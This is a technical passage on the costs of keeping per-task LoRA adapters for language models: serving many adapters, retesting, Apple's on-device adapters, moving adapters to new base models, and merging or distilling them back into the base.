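A server that merges LoRAs into the weights needs a separate copy of the base for each one. It can avoid this by computing BAx for each request, which adds less than 1 percent to the multiplications for Llama-2-7B at rank 16. Yet in the test by Zhang and colleagues, rank-4 LoRAs more than halved the model's output speed, a drop too large for the extra arithmetic to explain. A likelier cause is that each request in a batch needs different small matrices, which the GPU has to fetch and apply separately.

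Modules also make it harder to reuse stored computation. A server normally keeps its intermediate results for a text so that another request starting with the same text can skip that work, but results computed with one module are generally invalid for another. This is a particular problem for agents that pass the same long text through several modules.

Many papers cover serving many modules, but their results are hard to compare. Kliukovkin (2026) examined papers on 62 such systems in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, but didn't run any of the systems. Among the 47 that state a number of adapters, the median main experiment used 20, and ten papers reported a run with 1,000 or more. S-LoRA, a 2023 system that many later papers use as a baseline, handled up to 2,000 adapters in its developers' tests, but its public code hasn't changed since January 2024.

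Twenty-seven papers compare their systems with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and report speed-ups from a few percent to 57.9 times. Kliukovkin found that "vLLM" meant at least five different setups. In 17 papers it meant the program's own method for serving many adapters, and in six it meant merging adapters into the weights, which is slow when requests keep switching between adapters. The largest speed-ups are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would gain over a current version of vLLM.

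It is also unclear how evenly real requests are spread across modules. Kliukovkin found no public log of language-model requests that records which adapter each one used. In a census of 7,051 public adapters, 1 percent received 30 percent of the downloads. If requests are as uneven as downloads, a server can keep the few popular modules in GPU memory and load the rest when needed.

### Choosing mixtures and testing again

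Joint retraining also requires choosing each task's share of the data again, whereas per-task modules need no shares. The rule in the *Olmix* study was to train at least three tiny models per domain, plus three more, for each search. Growing from one domain to ten, one at a time, and searching from scratch after each addition would take at least 189 tiny models. Keeping the old proportions and treating the old mixture as a single domain would lower the minimum to 81.

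Testing also takes more work with each added task. If the developer has to test every task after every addition, K additions take K(K + 1)/2 task evaluations. Ten additions therefore take 55, compared with ten if only the new task needs testing.

*ESCROW* (2026) describes an agent for business workflows that went through four rounds of updates, each based on 210 cases from a 15-day period. When later revisions and tests left out the cases solved in earlier rounds, the agent's score on older cases fell from 0.857 to 0.7. The agent learned new cases about as well when the old ones were included.

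If the base is frozen and the task labels are known, old tasks don't need to be benchmarked again. Checking that the files of the base and the old modules haven't changed is enough, as long as the software that runs the model also stays the same, since a new version can round numbers differently. Shi and colleagues checked the files by comparing digital fingerprints.

When a router picks one module per input, the developer can check the old tasks without rerunning the full benchmark. The developer only needs to run the router on a stored set of old inputs and compare its choices with the earlier ones. Inputs that go to the same module as before get the same answers. If 300 of 10,000 stored inputs now go to a different module, only those 300 need new answers and new scores. This shortcut fails when several modules are active together.

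Even with a frozen base, the developer has to test each new module, including whether the model still refuses dangerous requests when the module is on. The developer also has to test any combination of modules that users can activate together.

### Apple's on-device adapters

A frozen base protects old tasks only until the base changes, and then every module needs retraining and testing again. For example, from 2025 app developers could train their own LoRA adapters for Apple's on-device language model. Apple's toolkit guide, *Foundation Models adapter training*, explains that each version of the toolkit contains the files for one version of the model. Developers who want to support different operating system versions must train a separate adapter for each toolkit version.

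An adapter takes up about 160 megabytes. Apple advises developers to keep adapters on a server, so that each person downloads only the one that fits their device, and to test every adapter on every model version. Ten adapters for each of three model versions would mean 30 training runs, 30 rounds of testing and 4.8 gigabytes on the server. Apple recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic skill and more than 5,000 for a complex one, and developers have to keep those examples for the next version. Because retraining takes work, Apple suggests trying better prompts or tool calls first.

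*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's base model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, or about once every four months. Apple announced its third generation of foundation models that June, according to *Apple's third-generation Foundation Models explained* (Mendes, 2026). The last release of Apple's adapter training toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of its operating systems. When a developer asked for an update in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was that "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27".

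Developers who build on someone else's base therefore also risk losing the ability to attach modules at all, while owners can decide when their base changes.

### Carrying a module to a new base

The simplest way to avoid retraining is to attach the old module to the new base. This is possible only if the layers have the same shapes, and even then the module can lose accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained personal adapters for 19 people, who had each tagged 92 to 251 films, and then replaced the base, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a later version with the same architecture. The copied adapters were 7.2 points less accurate than before, and 23 percent of the answers that had been right became wrong.

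A new model generation usually changes the architecture too. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B reduced the number of layers from 28 to 24, replaced three quarters of the attention layers with a different kind of layer and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so the old adapter no longer fitted. A general film-tagging adapter scored 15.4 points lower than the personal one.

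Chen and colleagues therefore use the old model with its adapter as a teacher. The phone runs the teacher on stored film descriptions, saves the probability it gives each of the 15 tags, and removes it from memory. The phone then trains a new adapter on the new base to match those probabilities. Because the method compares tags instead of tokens, the two models can have different vocabularies. Accuracy stayed at its pre-upgrade level and was at most 1.7 points below that of adapters retrained on the people's own tags.

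The method needs the stored descriptions but not the tags people chose, and it trains for more steps than ordinary retraining. Moving one adapter to a 4-billion-parameter model took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20 percent of the battery. The old base also has to remain available until the move is complete. When no descriptions were stored, public or generated prompts recovered much of the accuracy, but usually less than stored descriptions did.

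Other methods adapt the old module's parameters. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the weight matrices of the two bases and converts the module without data or training. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, instead compare the two bases on the same texts. If X_S and X_T hold the inputs that a layer receives in the old and new base, they find the matrix T that makes

X_T · T ≈ X_S

and replace the LoRA's matrix A with A·Tᵀ, so that the module receives inputs close to those it learned from. Each pair of bases needs T only once, however many modules there are. The converted module is only a starting point, and Dinh and colleagues still train it on the task. With the same number of steps, it beat a fresh LoRA on most of their tasks. The two bases in this test were a Qwen language model and its image-reading relative, which are closely related. Chen and colleagues tried a published weight-mapping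 method on an upgrade between two Phi models, and it performed poorly.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, measured how much training a good starting point can save. They estimate that one LoRA takes about 4 GPU-hours to train, so a company with 2,000 of them would need 8,000 GPU-hours each time the base model changes. Their method starts from a weighted sum of the old module and a low-rank version of the change in the base. It tests 20 pairs of weights on a small validation set, then trains with a penalty, strong at first, that keeps the module near its starting point. It reached 91 percent accuracy in 28,802 seconds when judging whether one sentence follows from another, while a fresh LoRA took 255,328 seconds, 8.9 times as long.

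That was the largest saving, and it came under favorable conditions. Xu and colleagues changed the base by training a rank-64 LoRA on one more dataset, which is a much smaller change than moving to a new model generation with different layers. Choosing the weights also took time, 4,573 seconds for a general-knowledge test.

### How often the base can change

Suppose the base changes several times while a developer adds K modules, and that n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of old modules at each change. If fitting a module to the new base takes a share φ of its original training, the total is

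cK + φ · c · (n₁ + n₂ + …)

The table gives the cost of ten modules of 25,000 steps each, assuming that the base changes just as a new task arrives.

| Base changes | Modules retrained in full (φ = 1) | Modules adapted for a quarter of the steps (φ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Once, at the tenth addition | 475,000 | 306,250 |
| At every fifth addition | 575,000 | 331,250 |
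| At every second addition | 875,000 | 406,250 |
| At every addition | 1,375,000 | 531,250 |

Joint retraining takes 1,375,000 steps in every row because each run can start from the newest base. Modules lose their advantage in steps when the base changes at every addition and each module needs full retraining. If the base changes more often than that, both methods must retrain every task each time, so each extra change adds the same number of steps to both. Modules take fewer steps than a constant budget of 100,000 steps per update if the base changes at every second addition, and more if it changes at every addition.

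Replay with a shared budget is more competitive, at 325,000 steps. The difference of 75,000 steps is enough to retrain only three modules once. But replay has this advantage only when the developer keeps training the existing model, because its tasks then carry over to the next version. If a new model replaces the old one, every task needs training again, even with replay.

For a developer who can't train the base, the alternative to a module is often a longer prompt. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) compares text and parameter changes by their fixed cost and their cost per use. If a module takes κ more compute to prepare and saves s per request, it breaks even after κ/s requests. If κ is 4 GPU-hours (14,400 GPU-seconds), as Xu and colleagues estimate, and s is 0.05 GPU-seconds, that is 288,000 requests. If the base changes every four months, as Apple's did, the module needs about 2,400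 requests a day to break even before it becomes obsolete.

### Folding modules back into the base

Merging modules into the base weights frees the memory they take up. But a merged LoRA applies to every input, so old tasks are no longer protected from its effects. Merging also creates a new version of the base, so any module that wasn't merged has to be adapted to it.

A developer can avoid this by merging all the modules into the base at once. Suppose the developer adds ten modules and distills everything into the base after the fifth and tenth additions. With d = c/10 as before, this takes 250,000 steps for the modules and 37,500 for the two rounds of distillation. The model never has more than five modules, and no module needs retraining for a new base. If the task labels are known, the developer tests all the tasks only twice, for 23 task evaluations in total instead of 55. However, the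 developer has to keep prompts for every task and accept whatever the distillation loses.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a smaller system that incorporates updates automatically. It keeps training a LoRA on new problems, and after more than 2,000 training records it either merges the LoRA into the base or fine-tunes all the weights. To limit forgetting, a quarter of the examples used in LoRA training come from earlier releases and another quarter are the base model's own answers. Fixing these shares avoids having to tune the mixture, but only half of the examples are new.

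Researchers at Google have proposed a more elaborate version, which they compare to sleep. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use a model with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each block can also hold small low-rank experts. When the faster block is due to change, the model first passes on what that block has learned, in three stages:

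1. The model computes the faster block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a new low-rank expert to the slower block and trains only that expert. The teacher is the model before the change. The student has the faster block's new weights but none of that block's experts, so the new expert has to make up the difference.
3. It applies the new weights, clears the faster block's experts and activates the new one.

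Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, presents a method meant to let language models keep learning new facts after release. The training combines on-policy distillation with a reward for continuing the teacher's texts as the teacher did. A separate "dreaming" phase then trains the model on data it generates itself.

This slows growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose a third block, which almost never changes, follows the other two. Over 100,000 steps, the fastest block passes on its knowledge 100 times. The middle block clears its experts every 10,000 steps, so it never holds more than about ten. The last block gains one expert every 10,000 steps and keeps all ten, because it has no slower block to pass them to. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving the parameters in advance and switching them on when needed, which keeps memory constant until the reserve runs out.

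The tests used three text classification datasets in which new categories arrive over time, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The method was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and than a model without the sleep phase. New categories of text are much more alike than math, safety and tool use, so these results are weak evidence that the method could add very different tasks.
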